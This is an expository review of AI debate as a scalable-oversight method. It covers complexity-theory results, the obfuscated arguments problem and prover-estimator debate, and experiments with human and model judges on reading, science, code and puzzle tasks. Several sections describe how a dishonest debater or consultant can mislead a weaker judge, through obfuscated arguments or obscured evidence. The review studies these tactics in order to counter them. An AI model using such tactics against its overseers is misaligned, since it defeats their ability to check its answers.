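Chen and colleagues propose training debaters to cooperate by rewarding each message for how much information it adds about the correct answer, rather than for how well it persuades the judge. A developer would need to know the correct answer to compute that reward directly, and debate is meant for questions where the developer doesn't know it.

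## Why two debaters with the same knowledge can still help a judge

A second model can help a judge without adding any knowledge, even if it is a copy of the first. A model that has given a wrong answer has no incentive to show the judge the error, but an opponent that wins by discrediting the answer does. The opponent helps by pointing the judge to the actual error among the many things that might be wrong.

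### Narrowing a long calculation to one step

Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a debate about the number of primes in a range. Suppose the question is how many primes lie below 64. The answer is 18, but Alice claims 19. The judge can add and can test whether one number is prime, but has no time to test them all. So Alice must divide the range in half and state a count for each half. Bob picks the half whose count he thinks is wrong, Alice divides that half again, and they continue until a single number remains.

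| Range in dispute | True count | Alice's count | Alice's counts for the two halves | Half that Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–63 | 18 | 19 | 11 + 8 | 32–63 |
| 32–63 | 7 | 8 | 4 + 4 | 48–63 |
| 48–63 | 3 | 4 | 2 + 2 | 48–55 |
| 48–55 | 1 | 2 | 1 + 1 | 48–51 |
| 48–51 | 0 | 1 | 0 + 1 | 50–51 |
| 50–51 | 0 | 1 | 0 + 1 | 51 |

The judge tests 51, finds that it equals 3 × 17, and rules against Alice. In the whole debate, the judge did six additions and tested one number. Each round halves the range, so about 40 rounds would settle a dispute over the primes below a trillion.

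However Alice chooses her two counts, they have to add up to the total she is defending, so if the total is wrong, at least one of the counts is wrong too. If she had said 18, the correct total, she could have given the true count every time, and any challenge from Bob would have ended at a correct number.

The same method works for a long simulation. Alice states the result at the end and at the halfway point, Bob says which half contains the mistake, and they stop at a single step that the judge can check. (This version requires each step to have only one possible outcome.)

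Bob can help the judge even if he knows only what Alice knows. She may know that 51 isn't prime, but she wouldn't mention it if she had been told to defend 19. Without Bob, the judge could look for the mistake by checking at random. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* analyses this approach, using the example of an organiser who checks a conference schedule against a list of requirements for speakers and rooms. If the schedule breaks one requirement out of 1,000, a random check has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing the conflict, and the organiser would need 950 different checks for a 95% chance. An opponent who knows about the conflict can point to it immediately.

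### What a judge can settle with one model and with two

Complexity theory makes this comparison precise by identifying which problems each arrangement can settle. The judge is a program that runs in *polynomial time*, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length.

If this judge reads one written proof, it can settle the problems in the class *NP*. These are yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a proof short enough for the judge to check. "Is 2,047 composite?" is an example, because the judge can confirm a "yes" by multiplying the factors 23 and 89.

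In a debate, Alice's argument must also survive Bob's reply. With one statement each, Alice wins if

there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = 1,

where q is the question, x is her statement, y is his, and H is the judge's verdict, with 1 meaning that Alice is right. Every further exchange adds another "there is" and "for every". If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, Irving and colleagues show that optimal debate settles every problem in *PSPACE*. This class contains everything a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes counting primes, and deciding who wins a turn-limited game of Go under perfect play. Theorists widely believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, though nobody has proved it. Irving and colleagues present the result as an analogy and don't expect trained models to solve all such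 problems.

The step from NP to PSPACE can't be credited entirely to the second model, because the judge also goes from reading a finished proof to following an exchange. In 1992 Adi Shamir published a proof that a judge who asks a *single* model random questions can also settle everything in PSPACE.

The judge in Shamir's protocol has the model restate the calculation in terms of polynomials and then asks for their values at random points. Two different polynomials of degree 10 agree at no more than 10 points. If the judge chooses among a million points, a false polynomial therefore passes at most one time in 100,000, and the model can't prepare because it can't predict the point. For tasks with an exact mathematical definition, a second model doesn't increase the range of tasks that a judge who can do this algebra can check. The judge in the 2018 theorem needs neither random numbers nor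 algebra.

Most tasks that people want to supervise have no such definition, because the right answer depends partly on human judgement. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) treat human judgement as a black box, a source of answers whose workings no one can write down. They point out that the theorem about debate still holds when a calculation can consult a black box, but Shamir's theorem does not.

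*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) uses a result by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan to explain why a single model falls short. Suppose a contract has 10,000 clauses and is acceptable only if a lawyer would approve every one. The lawyer's opinion of one clause doesn't determine their opinion of the next, so no algebra can connect these opinions. If one clause is bad, a judge who has the lawyer read 100 clauses at random has a 1% chance of finding it. If a second model points out the bad clause, the lawyer has to read only that one.

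Chen, Kalai and Xi still want to avoid using a second model, because debate assumes that the two models are equally able and that one of them is truthful. They prove that one model is enough in two situations. In the first, the task is *robust*, which means its result stays the same even if a small share of the human answers are wrong. If a false conclusion requires at least 5% of the answers to be wrong, 60 random checks will find a wrong answer about 95% of the time. In the second, the black box has a simple algebraic form, as a suitably encoded database does. The model commits to its answers cryptographically before the judge picks a random point to check. One query is then enough, provided the model lacks the computing power to break the cryptography.

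They suggest that people could make many tasks robust through redundancy, such as by asking several experts and taking the majority answer. That wouldn't be enough for the contract, because even with 11 lawyers per clause, six wrong answers out of 110,000 could reverse the verdict if they were all about the same clause. A second model helps most with tasks like this, where the answer can depend on one detail. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) notes a limit even there. A second model can shorten verification where one model can't, but it doesn't make it possible to keep the evidence private from the judge, because a dishonest debater can reveal it.

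### Debaters with limited computing power

In the 2018 theorem, the debaters have unlimited computing power. To dispute Alice's count of the primes below a trillion, Bob has to know the true counts, and on harder problems the honest debater might need longer than the age of the universe. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) therefore designed *doubly-efficient debate*, in which an honest debater does little more work than it would take to solve the problem and still wins against a liar with unlimited computing power.

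In the simplest form of debate, Alice writes out the whole calculation, Bob names one step, and the judge checks that step. For a calculation of T steps, the honest debater's work grows in proportion to T log T, but the number of human judgements doesn't grow with T. In *cross-examination*, the debaters and the judge can also question fresh copies of either debater that haven't seen the rest of the exchange. A lying debater finds it harder to stay consistent when its copies answer separately. Using identical copies helps because it leaves no explanation other than lying when they disagree.

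People don't always agree about a step, so in another version Alice predicts how they would answer. In the paper's example, a researcher asks for a review of studies on caffeine and learning. Alice leaves out one study and says there is a 3/4 probability that a person would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, the judge asks human raters, and Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 3/4.

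Small errors in these predictions could add up over a long review. The theorem therefore needs a limit, K, on how much the final result can change relative to a change in the predictions, and the number of human judgements grows as K². This number doesn't depend on the length of the task, but the published protocol, taken literally, requires about 20 million answers to the disputed question when K = 1. (A version of the theorem that the same authors formalized in the proof assistant Lean has different constants.) The result describes how the number of human judgements scales and doesn't provide a practical procedure.

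A more basic restriction is that Alice has to write out a complete argument, in steps that people could check given enough time. In the debate about primes, she only had to give counts for the ranges that Bob challenged. This *recursive* form is much shorter, but a dishonest debater can exploit it.

### Obfuscated arguments

Beth Barnes described this weakness in 2020 as the *obfuscated arguments problem*. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) explains it with prime numbers. Let x be the product of two primes, each hundreds of digits long. Both debaters can quickly learn that x is composite by using the Miller–Rabin test, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody knows a fast way to find them.

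Alice claims that x is prime. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and says that each range contains no factor. Bob knows that one of these statements is false, but he can't tell which. If he guesses, Alice divides the range he chose into ten smaller ones. By the end he will almost certainly be disputing a number that isn't a factor, and the judge will side with Alice. Bob could make a better case by showing the judge the Miller–Rabin test, but the recursive protocol lets him challenge only the steps of Alice's argument.

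The judge can't solve this by rejecting every argument of this kind, because an honest Alice could make the same argument in the same words if x really were prime. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, obfuscated arguments also appeared without prompting in earlier experiments.

This limits how much two debaters with the same knowledge can help a judge. In the debate over 51, Bob knew where the mistake was. Here both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither can explain why in a way that the judge could check. The claim that lies are harder to defend than to refute therefore fails here, even though the debaters are perfectly matched.

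### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025) respond by no longer requiring Bob to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into subclaims, but Bob, the estimator, only gives the probability that each one is true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that subclaim, and Alice earns points if Bob's new estimates differ from his earlier one in the direction she predicted. In the last round, human judgement replaces Bob's estimates.

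Suppose that exactly one of Alice's ten ranges contains a factor and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each range a 90% chance of containing none. He can still be certain that x is composite, since he expects exactly one of the ten statements to be false. In a one-round version of the game, Alice picks a range and says that 90% is too low. Nine times out of ten she is right and gains 0.1, and one time in ten she is wrong and loses 0.9, so on average she gains nothing. To do better, she would need to know something about where the factor is.

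The proof extends this reasoning to any dishonest strategy. It constructs Bob as a small circuit that calls on strategies available to Alice, so he needs more computation than she does but no separate expertise. However, the construction uses the true answers to decide which calls to make, so the proof shows that a suitable Bob exists but not how training would find him.

The protocol also has to let an honest Alice win, which depends on two assumptions. For most questions, she must be able to answer every subclaim in her argument correctly. Her argument must also be *stable*, meaning small errors in the subclaims' probabilities have only a small effect on the conclusion's probability. If each subclaim's probability is off by at most ε, the probability of reaching the wrong conclusion can be at most ρε, where a smaller ρ means a more stable argument.

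The argument about ten ranges has ρ = 10, because one wrong range is enough to overturn it. When x is prime, a dishonest Bob could insist that it's composite while misjudging each range by only 10 percentage points, so Alice would gain very little by catching him. The paper contrasts this with the claim that most studies support a drug, when two thirds of them do. In that case ρ = 4, and Bob would have to misjudge at least one study by at least 25 points to reverse the conclusion with certainty.

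If the prover knows only unstable arguments for a true claim, the protocol will reject the claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safer failure, since false claims still lose on average whether or not the argument for them is stable. They suggest using proof-checking software for mathematical proofs, where one wrong step invalidates the proof, and reserving prover-estimator debate for conclusions that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. A July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the original definition of stability that had invalidated the main theorem.

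Stability also determines how much training the method needs. With q subclaims per round and d rounds, ordinary recursive debate may take about qᵈ debates before one exposes a flaw, while the new protocol needs on the order of ρᵈ. For q = 10, ρ = 4 and d = 3, that is roughly 64 debates instead of 1,000. But the bound on Bob's computation contains the factor 2³ᵠ, which is about a billion when q = 10 and 4,096 when q = 4. The protocol saves the most when ρ is far below q, but q has to stay small, which limits the savings. A trained estimator might need much less computation than this bound allows, but nobody has shown that yet.

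The guarantee is also weaker than in the debate about primes. The payoffs encourage the prover to answer correctly on average, but the judge can still reach a wrong verdict in a particular debate.

### How much the judge has to read

Human time is limited, so how much of a transcript the judge must read matters more than its length. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) define *debate query complexity* as the smallest number of bits, from the question and the transcript together, that a judge must read to decide correctly. They model a calculation as a circuit of simple logical gates. One debater, Alice, writes down the output of every gate, and the other, Bob, points to one that he says is wrong. The judge reads which gate Bob chose, then Alice's values for that gate and its two inputs.

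For a circuit with m gates, this takes at most log₂(m) + 3 bits. A circuit with a trillion gates needs about 43 bits, 40 of them for the location. More generally, for every problem that debate can settle efficiently, the number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the question's length.

The judge has to read at least some of the debate. A judge who reads ℓ bits, choosing each on the basis of those before, can consult fewer than 2^ℓ different places across all possible debates. If any bit of a million-bit question could change the answer, the judge must be able to reach all of them, which takes about 20 bits. The theorems in Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2026) establish 20 bits as a minimum for such a question, although the paper says that around 20 are enough however complex the problem is. The upper limit on the number of bits needed rises with the size of the circuit, as the figure of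 43 shows. The paper also proves that a judge who chooses bits at random, and may be wrong up to a third of the time, still has to read at least 17 bits of such a debate in the worst case.

These results again assume debaters with unlimited computing power, and it's unknown whether the results hold without it. They also measure the judge's work in bits rather than effort, and a person may struggle to judge a single step out of context. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* cites 2020 experiments by Saunders and colleagues in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their opinions of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdicts were unreliable.

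### When the models' edge is what they have learned

Lechner and colleagues object to the assumption behind all these theorems that the debaters can carry out calculations the judge can't. According to the extended Church–Turing thesis, a computer, possibly a quantum one, can efficiently simulate any physical machine. If that is right, even a very advanced AI probably won't solve the hardest cases of NP problems, let alone PSPACE ones. When a system like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, seems to solve such a problem, it has more likely learned regularities in the cases that nature produces. Lechner and colleagues expect future models' advantage over people to consist largely of such learned facts.

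This objection is serious because it affects the last step of every protocol. Anyone can check that 51 is 3 × 17, but if a dispute narrows to whether a certain protein is stable at 60 °C, the judge needs a measurement or a trustworthy source. Irving and colleagues acknowledged this in 2018 with a simpler case, in which two debaters can't usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads if the judge never sees the coin. Doubly-efficient debate includes learned knowledge only of how people would answer a question, which doesn't cover facts that people don't know.

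The debaters also have to learn what the judge will accept. In the earlier example, where rivals are wrong half the time and cooperating debaters make at most one mistake, both debaters know the correct answer to every question except one. But they don't know which argument will persuade the judge. A proposer can therefore choose the right answer and still lose, so rewarding it for winning doesn't reliably teach it to choose the right answer. Lechner and colleagues define the *debate learning dimension*, which equals the number of mistakes the best cooperating debaters must make in the worst case. It depends on the possible judges as well as the possible answers.

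The economists Milgrom and Roberts studied the same difficulty in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), with experts who have a stake in the decision and can withhold evidence but can't forge it. One party may be enough if the decision-maker assumes the worst about anything left out, because withholding evidence then counts against that party. To do this, the decision-maker must know what the party wants and what it could have disclosed. Competition can substitute for this knowledge or sophistication, because whenever a wrong decision is likely, a party with opposed interests has a reason to produce the evidence that would correct it.

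Krishna and Morgan's *A Model of Expertise* (2001) studies experts who cannot prove what they say. Both experts know the truth, so neither can add anything the other doesn't know. Consulting both is always better than consulting one if they are biased in opposite directions, and never better if they are biased in the same direction. If rebuttals are allowed, the decision maker can even learn the whole truth. In this model, as in Milgrom and Roberts', the benefit comes from the conflict of interest. But each of Krishna and Morgan's experts prefers a decision that depends on the facts, while a debater who wants only to win prefers the same verdict whatever the facts are. Milgrom and Roberts' model, which has checkable evidence, is therefore the closer match for AI debate.

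### Where the two theories part

In Young's formula, debate between two identical models has no advantage over a single model. In the older theory, such a debate can lead a judge who could do little alone to a correct verdict. Both can be right because Young's formula is for a judge who already scores every output correctly, and that judge gains nothing from help with checking.

In the debate about primes, a judge who sees only the answers "18" and "19" has to guess, with a 50% chance of being right. If Bob argues as he did above, the judge picks the correct answer every time. This gain of 50 percentage points doesn't appear in Δ.

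The reverse is true of the consent form that needed both medical and legal knowledge. A judge who recognised the best form on sight would not need cross-examination or pointers to a bad clause, but would still benefit from a model that supplied the missing legal knowledge. The theorems about checking don't count this benefit, because they assume a question with a fixed answer and concern only whether the judge can be led to it.

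The theories also imply different choices of models. Under the formula, a second model is useful only if it knows something relevant that the first doesn't. Under the checking theory, the honest debater must be able to find the flaw in its opponent's claim, which is easier if it knows everything the opponent knows. If a legal model misstates a privacy rule, a medical model may be unable to correct it, while a copy of the legal model could.

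A copy of a model is good at catching claims the model knows, or could easily discover, to be false, but poor at catching its sincere mistakes. If Alice and Bob both believed that 51 was prime, they would agree on 19 and Bob would have nothing to dispute.

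## Experiments on what the debaters have that the judge lacks

Researchers first studied judges who lacked evidence, because a gap in evidence is easier to create than a gap in reasoning. They gave the debaters a text, withheld it from the judge, and compared the judge's verdict with a known answer. The debaters in this section's experiments were people or models that had been prompted, but not trained, to debate.

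### Debates about a hidden text

Most of these experiments use QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts. Its science-fiction stories are especially useful because a judge can't work out what happens in an obscure story from general knowledge.

The first results were negative. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, asked people who knew a text to write a convincing case for the right answer and another for a wrong one. Reading both cases did not help people who had not read the full text choose the right answer more often. Neither case replied to the other, so *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of counter-arguments. Judges still did about as well without any arguments as with them.

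Michael and colleagues got a positive result the following year with longer debates and skilled debaters. Nineteen people served as debaters and judges, 12 of them undergraduates on New York University's debate team. In each turn a debater could write 750 characters, of which up to 250 could be quotations that the software verified. A round revealed at most about 1.8% of an average story. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop.

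The scoring rule penalized the judge for prolonging the debate. The score was log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the probability the judge finally gave to the right answer and t is the number of times the judge prolonged the debate. For a judge who already gave the right answer 70%, another round raised the score only if it raised that probability above about 72.5%. Without this penalty, the debaters could eventually have quoted the whole story, and the judge would have had all the text they had.

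Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after consultancy, and the debates were about a third shorter. Before reading any arguments, judges had put the odds close to even in nearly every case. In 46% of the mistaken debate verdicts, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In 33%, the judge ended the debate before anyone could answer the judge's final line of reasoning. In consultancy, 52% of errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. Michael and colleagues expect the debate errors to become less common with more skilled debaters, and the consultancy errors to become more common with more skilled consultants.

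They found no difference between debate and consultancy when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. They suggest that GPT-4 was not yet good enough at arguing or deceiving, or that their prompts didn't bring out what it could do.

It is hard to say why this experiment succeeded and the earlier two failed, because they differed in several ways. In this one, the debates were longer, the judges could ask questions, and many of the debaters had competed before. The baselines also differed. Parrish and colleagues compared debate with giving the judge no arguments, while Michael and colleagues compared it with a consultant who defended the wrong answer half the time.

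Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, then got the method to work with models as debaters. Two copies of GPT-4 Turbo read a story of about 7,000 tokens (word fragments) and argued for three rounds. A program marked each quotation as verified or unverified, and the researchers told judges to trust only verified ones. To make the arguments more persuasive, the researchers generated 16 versions of each, and a model that had not read the story chose the one it judged most likely to win. Debate and consultancy transcripts had the same 900-word limit.

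| What the judge had | Model judge | Human judge |
|---|---|---|
| Question and two answers only | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |
| The whole story | 92.5% | about 89% |

(The last human figure comes from the people who tested QuALITY's hard questions, and Khan and colleagues expect that it would be higher on the questions they selected.)

For the model judge, debate closed about 60% of the gap between having no help and reading the story. The debaters had the same weights and the same text, so the improvement did not depend on any difference between them. Debate's lead over consultancy depended partly on a weak baseline, because the consultant was again assigned its answers.

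The same study varied how persuasive the models were. The judge's accuracy fell as consultants became more persuasive but rose as debaters did, because the debaters improved more at defending right answers than wrong ones. This matters for training, which would reward models for persuading the judge.

### When the judge can see the evidence

Verified quotations give the judge some of the missing story, and the judge can use them without trusting the debater or following the argument around them. Kenton and colleagues (2024) point out that judges in the experiments of Khan and colleagues did better with the quotations alone than with the quotations and arguments together. More rounds of debate did not help either. Much of the benefit in these experiments may therefore have come from reliably passing pieces of the text to the judge, and little from the debaters' attacks on each other.

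If the judge has seen all the information and still gets the answer wrong, a debater has to improve the judge's reasoning, but the judge evaluates the argument with the same limited ability that led to the mistake. Kenton and colleagues tested debate both with and without an information gap on GPQA, a set of science questions that are hard even with internet access. In one version, the debaters received an expert's explanation of the answer that the judge could not see, so a debater could quote the decisive passage. In the other version, nobody had an explanation, so the debater had to work out the reasoning and explain it to a judge who might not be able to follow it.

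They tested nine tasks, with 128 questions from each. Three involved a text hidden from the judge. The others covered general knowledge, common misconceptions, school mathematics, formal logic, science, and college questions with images. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters and consultants, and the judges were the same model and three weaker ones.

On the tasks with hidden text, debate beat both consultancy and the judge's unaided answers for every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B. But every judge did best by reading the text itself. On the text-only tasks where the judge saw everything, debate still beat consultancy with assigned answers, but its record against the unaided judge was mixed:

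| Judge | Debate compared with the judge's own answer |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same model as the debaters | Worse |

Kenton and colleagues consider the two middle judges the most informative, because Gemma 7B was probably too weak to benefit from the arguments and Gemini 1.5 Pro had everything the debaters had. They conclude that debate gave a small benefit or none. They also suggest that debate may be at a disadvantage because developers train models much more to answer questions than to judge arguments.

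The debaters sometimes gave the judge the help it needed. Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates on logic problems that their strongest judge had decided wrongly. The judge had made a logical error in 11 of them, and the losing debater had often identified the flaw in its opponent's case.

Cutting the debates from three turns to one made no significant difference. The debaters spoke simultaneously, so in a one-turn debate neither had read the other's argument. The judge received a separate case for each answer, which is very close to double consultancy. Debate's benefit over ordinary consultancy may therefore have come from the judge hearing both sides rather than from the debaters responding to each other.

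Experiments with newer models have also given mixed results. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about little-known scientific and technological developments, with no hidden text. Model judges answered first alone and then after reading the debate. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o hardly changed. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which was not quite statistically significant, and the small model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of the stronger judges were already right about 85% of the time or more, so they had little to gain. Human judges started with much lower accuracy and improved.

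### Five pairings on code and logic

Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps a judge who can already see the whole problem. They compared proposer-critic debate with a baseline of open consultancy. The critic was a copy of the proposer, and the judge was a weaker model.

The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems from CodeContests+ and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. In each puzzle, a solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. A program counted as correct if it passed a set of hidden tests, and a puzzle answer counted as correct if every cell was right.

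The table gives the results for the five pairings of debater and judge. One point is 0.01 of macro-F1.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Critic's lead over the judge | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | 19 points | 14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | 16 points | 14.0 points |
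| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | 12 points | 15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | −6 points | 1.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | 1 point | −0.2 points |

The first three gains are statistically significant and the last two are not. The puzzle gains are imprecise because there were only 120 puzzles. Their 95% confidence intervals run from about 6 to 23 points for Gemini and 6 to 26 for Opus. For the last two pairings, the experiment was large enough to show that a gain of more than 3 to 5 points is unlikely, but it could have missed a smaller one.

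Most of the improvement over consultancy came from judges accepting fewer wrong answers. With a critic, wrong answers that the judge accepted fell from 16.0% to 8.7% of all answers for the large Qwen pairing, from 18.3% to 8.3% for Gemini, and from 27.7% to 18.5% for Opus 4.5. Judges rejected no more right answers than under consultancy. By a rough calculation from the published counts, the Qwen judge went from accepting about 61% of the wrong answers it saw to 33%, and the Opus judge from 70% to 47%.

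The pattern for Opus changes when the judge in a debate is compared with one that sees only the answer, without the proposer's defence. The answer-only judge accepted wrong answers slightly less often, but it also rejected many right ones. These wrongly rejected answers made up 21.0% of all answers, compared with 0.8% under debate. So the critic helped there mainly by making the judge less likely to reject right answers to puzzles it couldn't solve.

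### The critic's lead over the judge

Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions for debate to help. First, the critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. They measure this by comparing the critic's macro-F1, based on its decisions to agree or disagree, with the macro-F1 of a judge who sees only the proposer's answer. The "critic's lead" column in the table above is calculated from their published counts of right and wrong verdicts.

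Other measures of ability did not distinguish the pairings where debate helped from the two where it failed. Every debater model was better at judging answers than at finding them, including in the two that failed. The judge's own ability to solve the problems didn't predict the result either. Gemini 3 Flash solved an eighth of the puzzles and benefited greatly from debate, while gpt-oss-20B solved 59% of the programming problems and did not benefit.

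Calculated from Elasky and colleagues' counts, the critic's macro-F1 in the gpt-oss pairing was 0.73, while the judge's was 0.79 alone. They describe the critic as slightly behind and the difference as within the noise, but the gap is larger than that suggests, so the judge had little reason to adopt this critic's opinions.

The first condition is partly true by construction. In the three successful pairings, the judge's macro-F1 after hearing the critic was within 3 points of the critic's own. If a judge ends up scoring about as well as the critic, its improvement will roughly equal the gap between the critic's score and its own initial score. A judge that does badly alone will therefore start far behind the critic and improve a lot.

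An additional experiment with the large Qwen pairing shows this. Elasky and colleagues kept the same answers and arguments but replaced the judge with the same 122B model as the debaters. They also tried a simpler prompt that did not tell the judge to distrust the proposer or work through an independent check.

| Judge and prompt | Answer only | Consultancy | Answer and critic's opening | Full debate | Gain over consultancy |
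|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35B, original prompt | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 | 14.0 points |
| 35B, simpler prompt | 0.746 | 0.774 | 0.847 | 0.847 | 7.3 points |
| 122B, original prompt | 0.801 | 0.805 | 0.847 | 0.837 | 3.3 points |
| 122B, simpler prompt | 0.788 | 0.820 | 0.846 | 0.839 | 1.9 points |

The judge's scores with a critic hardly vary, so almost all the variation in the gain comes from how well the judge does without one. The smaller judge's gain fell from 14 points to 7.3 under a simpler prompt that did not push it to overrule correct answers, and Elasky and colleagues treat the lower figure as the more reliable estimate for this pairing. When the judge was as capable as the debaters, the gain was small under the original prompt and not statistically significant under the simpler one.

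If the judge only matches the critic, a developer could skip the judge, use the critic's verdict as the label and get about the same accuracy. The usual reason for keeping the judge is that the developer doesn't trust the stronger model and wants a weaker but trusted one to make the decision. This experiment can't show whether the judge would protect against a misleading critic, because the critics had no reason to mislead it. The prompts for the programming tasks described the exchange as a collaborative review and told the critic that it would lose if it objected to a solution that the judge found correct.

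### Checking a claim or repeating it

The second condition is that the judge checks whether the critic's objection is correct, rather than summarising it as testimony.

One of the programming problems gives an example of successful checking. The task was to build a tree with n nodes in which the sizes of all the subtrees add up to a given number s. The proposer's program rejected inputs in which s was less than n. That limit is too low. The flattest tree gives the smallest total, and its root's subtree has n nodes while each of the other n − 1 subtrees has one, which adds up to 2n − 1. With three nodes, the smallest total is 5, so a program that accepts s = 3 is wrong.

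Without a critic, the judge checked the program on the problem's sample inputs, found that it worked, and accepted it. When the critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge derived it independently, tried a small input that broke the program, and changed its verdict, without having to solve the original problem.

In a debate from the gpt-oss pairing, the critic also found a real error. The program printed 4 for the input n = 0, when the correct output was 1. The judge wrote out a table of test cases in which the program handled n = 0 separately and printed 1, but the program contained no such step. Based on this mistake, the judge dismissed the objection and reported 99% confidence.

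Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus read the judges' explanations and record whether the judge had done any checking of its own, such as tracing the code or constructing a counterexample. The table gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge had done so.

| Debaters and judge | Answer only | Consultancy | Answer and critic's opening | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 94% | 99% | 97% | 98% |
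| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 78% | 88% | 100% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 67% | 82% | 16% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 61% | 67% | 25% | 53% |

In the three pairings where debate helped, judges nearly always checked, with or without a critic. In the other two, they checked less often after a critic had spoken. For gpt-oss, the rate fell from 82% under consultancy to 31% in debate. For the small Qwen pairing, it fell from 67% to 53%, a drop close to the margin of error, but it was only 25% when the judge saw just the critic's opening.

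No human checked the reviewer's labels. The reviewer also belongs to the same model family as the highest-scoring judge, which makes comparisons between pairings less reliable than comparisons within a single pairing.

The evidence for this second condition is weaker than the evidence for the first. The gpt-oss judge checked 51 percentage points less often in debates than under consultancy, yet its macro-F1 was about the same (0.787 in debates and 0.777 under consultancy). If its accuracy depended on checking, the score should have fallen. The critic was also worse than this judge at recognising errors, so paying closer attention to it might not have raised the score much. A clear test would need a critic that is much better than the judge and a judge that doesn't check, or a critic that isn't much better and a judge that does. None of the five pairings provides such a test, because the two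 conditions either both held or both failed in each one.

However, asking a judge to check more helps only if it can check competently. When Kenton and colleagues (2024) asked their judges to reason step by step before deciding, accuracy stayed the same or fell. They suspected that weaker judges preferred their own poor reasoning to the debaters' better reasoning. Similarly, Elasky and colleagues' Qwen judge sometimes invented an error in a correct program and overruled both debaters.

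### Rebuttals and a second consultant

Elasky and colleagues also tested how much the later speeches contributed by showing the judge only the proposer's answer and the critic's first message. In the three successful pairings, the verdicts matched those from full debates in 94% to 99% of cases, and macro-F1 did not differ significantly. In the small Qwen pairing, however, rebuttals led the judge to accept 104 answers it would otherwise have rejected and to reject 28 it would otherwise have accepted. Macro-F1 still did not improve, because the judge accepted more wrong answers as well as more right ones.

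The critic reads the proposer's answer before responding, so its first message is already a reply. The experiment therefore shows that further replies added nothing, not that contradiction is useless. Together with the null results for extra rounds in the two 2024 studies, it suggests that untrained models make poor use of a long debate. The theories in which debaters narrow a dispute step by step depend on the debaters choosing each challenge strategically, and nobody had trained these models to do so. Elasky and colleagues leave open whether training would make rebuttals useful.

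The debates between humans in Michael and colleagues' study suggest the opposite. In a third of the judges' mistakes, the judge had ended the debate before the debaters could respond to the judge's latest reasoning. Those judges saw only short extracts of a story, so another round could give them new evidence, whereas the judges in Elasky and colleagues' study had the complete problem and answer from the start.

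Debate may also have helped only because the judge received more text, produced with more computation. To control for this, Elasky and colleagues ran two consultants, each of which wrote and defended its own answer without seeing the other's. Unlike in the double consultancy described earlier, both could give the same answer. Adding the second consultant raised macro-F1 for the large Qwen pairing by a statistically insignificant 2.1 points, to 0.717, and lowered it for the small pairing by 5.6 points.

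For the large pairing, 0.717 is still far below the judge's 0.833 in debates, so the critic seems to have contributed something that extra advocacy did not. But the researchers call this control preliminary and ran it only on the programming problems. It also doesn't show how the judge would do with two independent assessments of the same answer.

### How far the results carry

Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge. The three successes also involved the most capable models, so general ability, rather than the critic's lead, could explain them. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a less technical account of the study by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, summarises the result by saying that debate helped when the judge was above a capability threshold. If capability explains the results, a better judge should benefit more from the same critic.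 In the experiment that upgraded the Qwen judge, the better judge benefited less.

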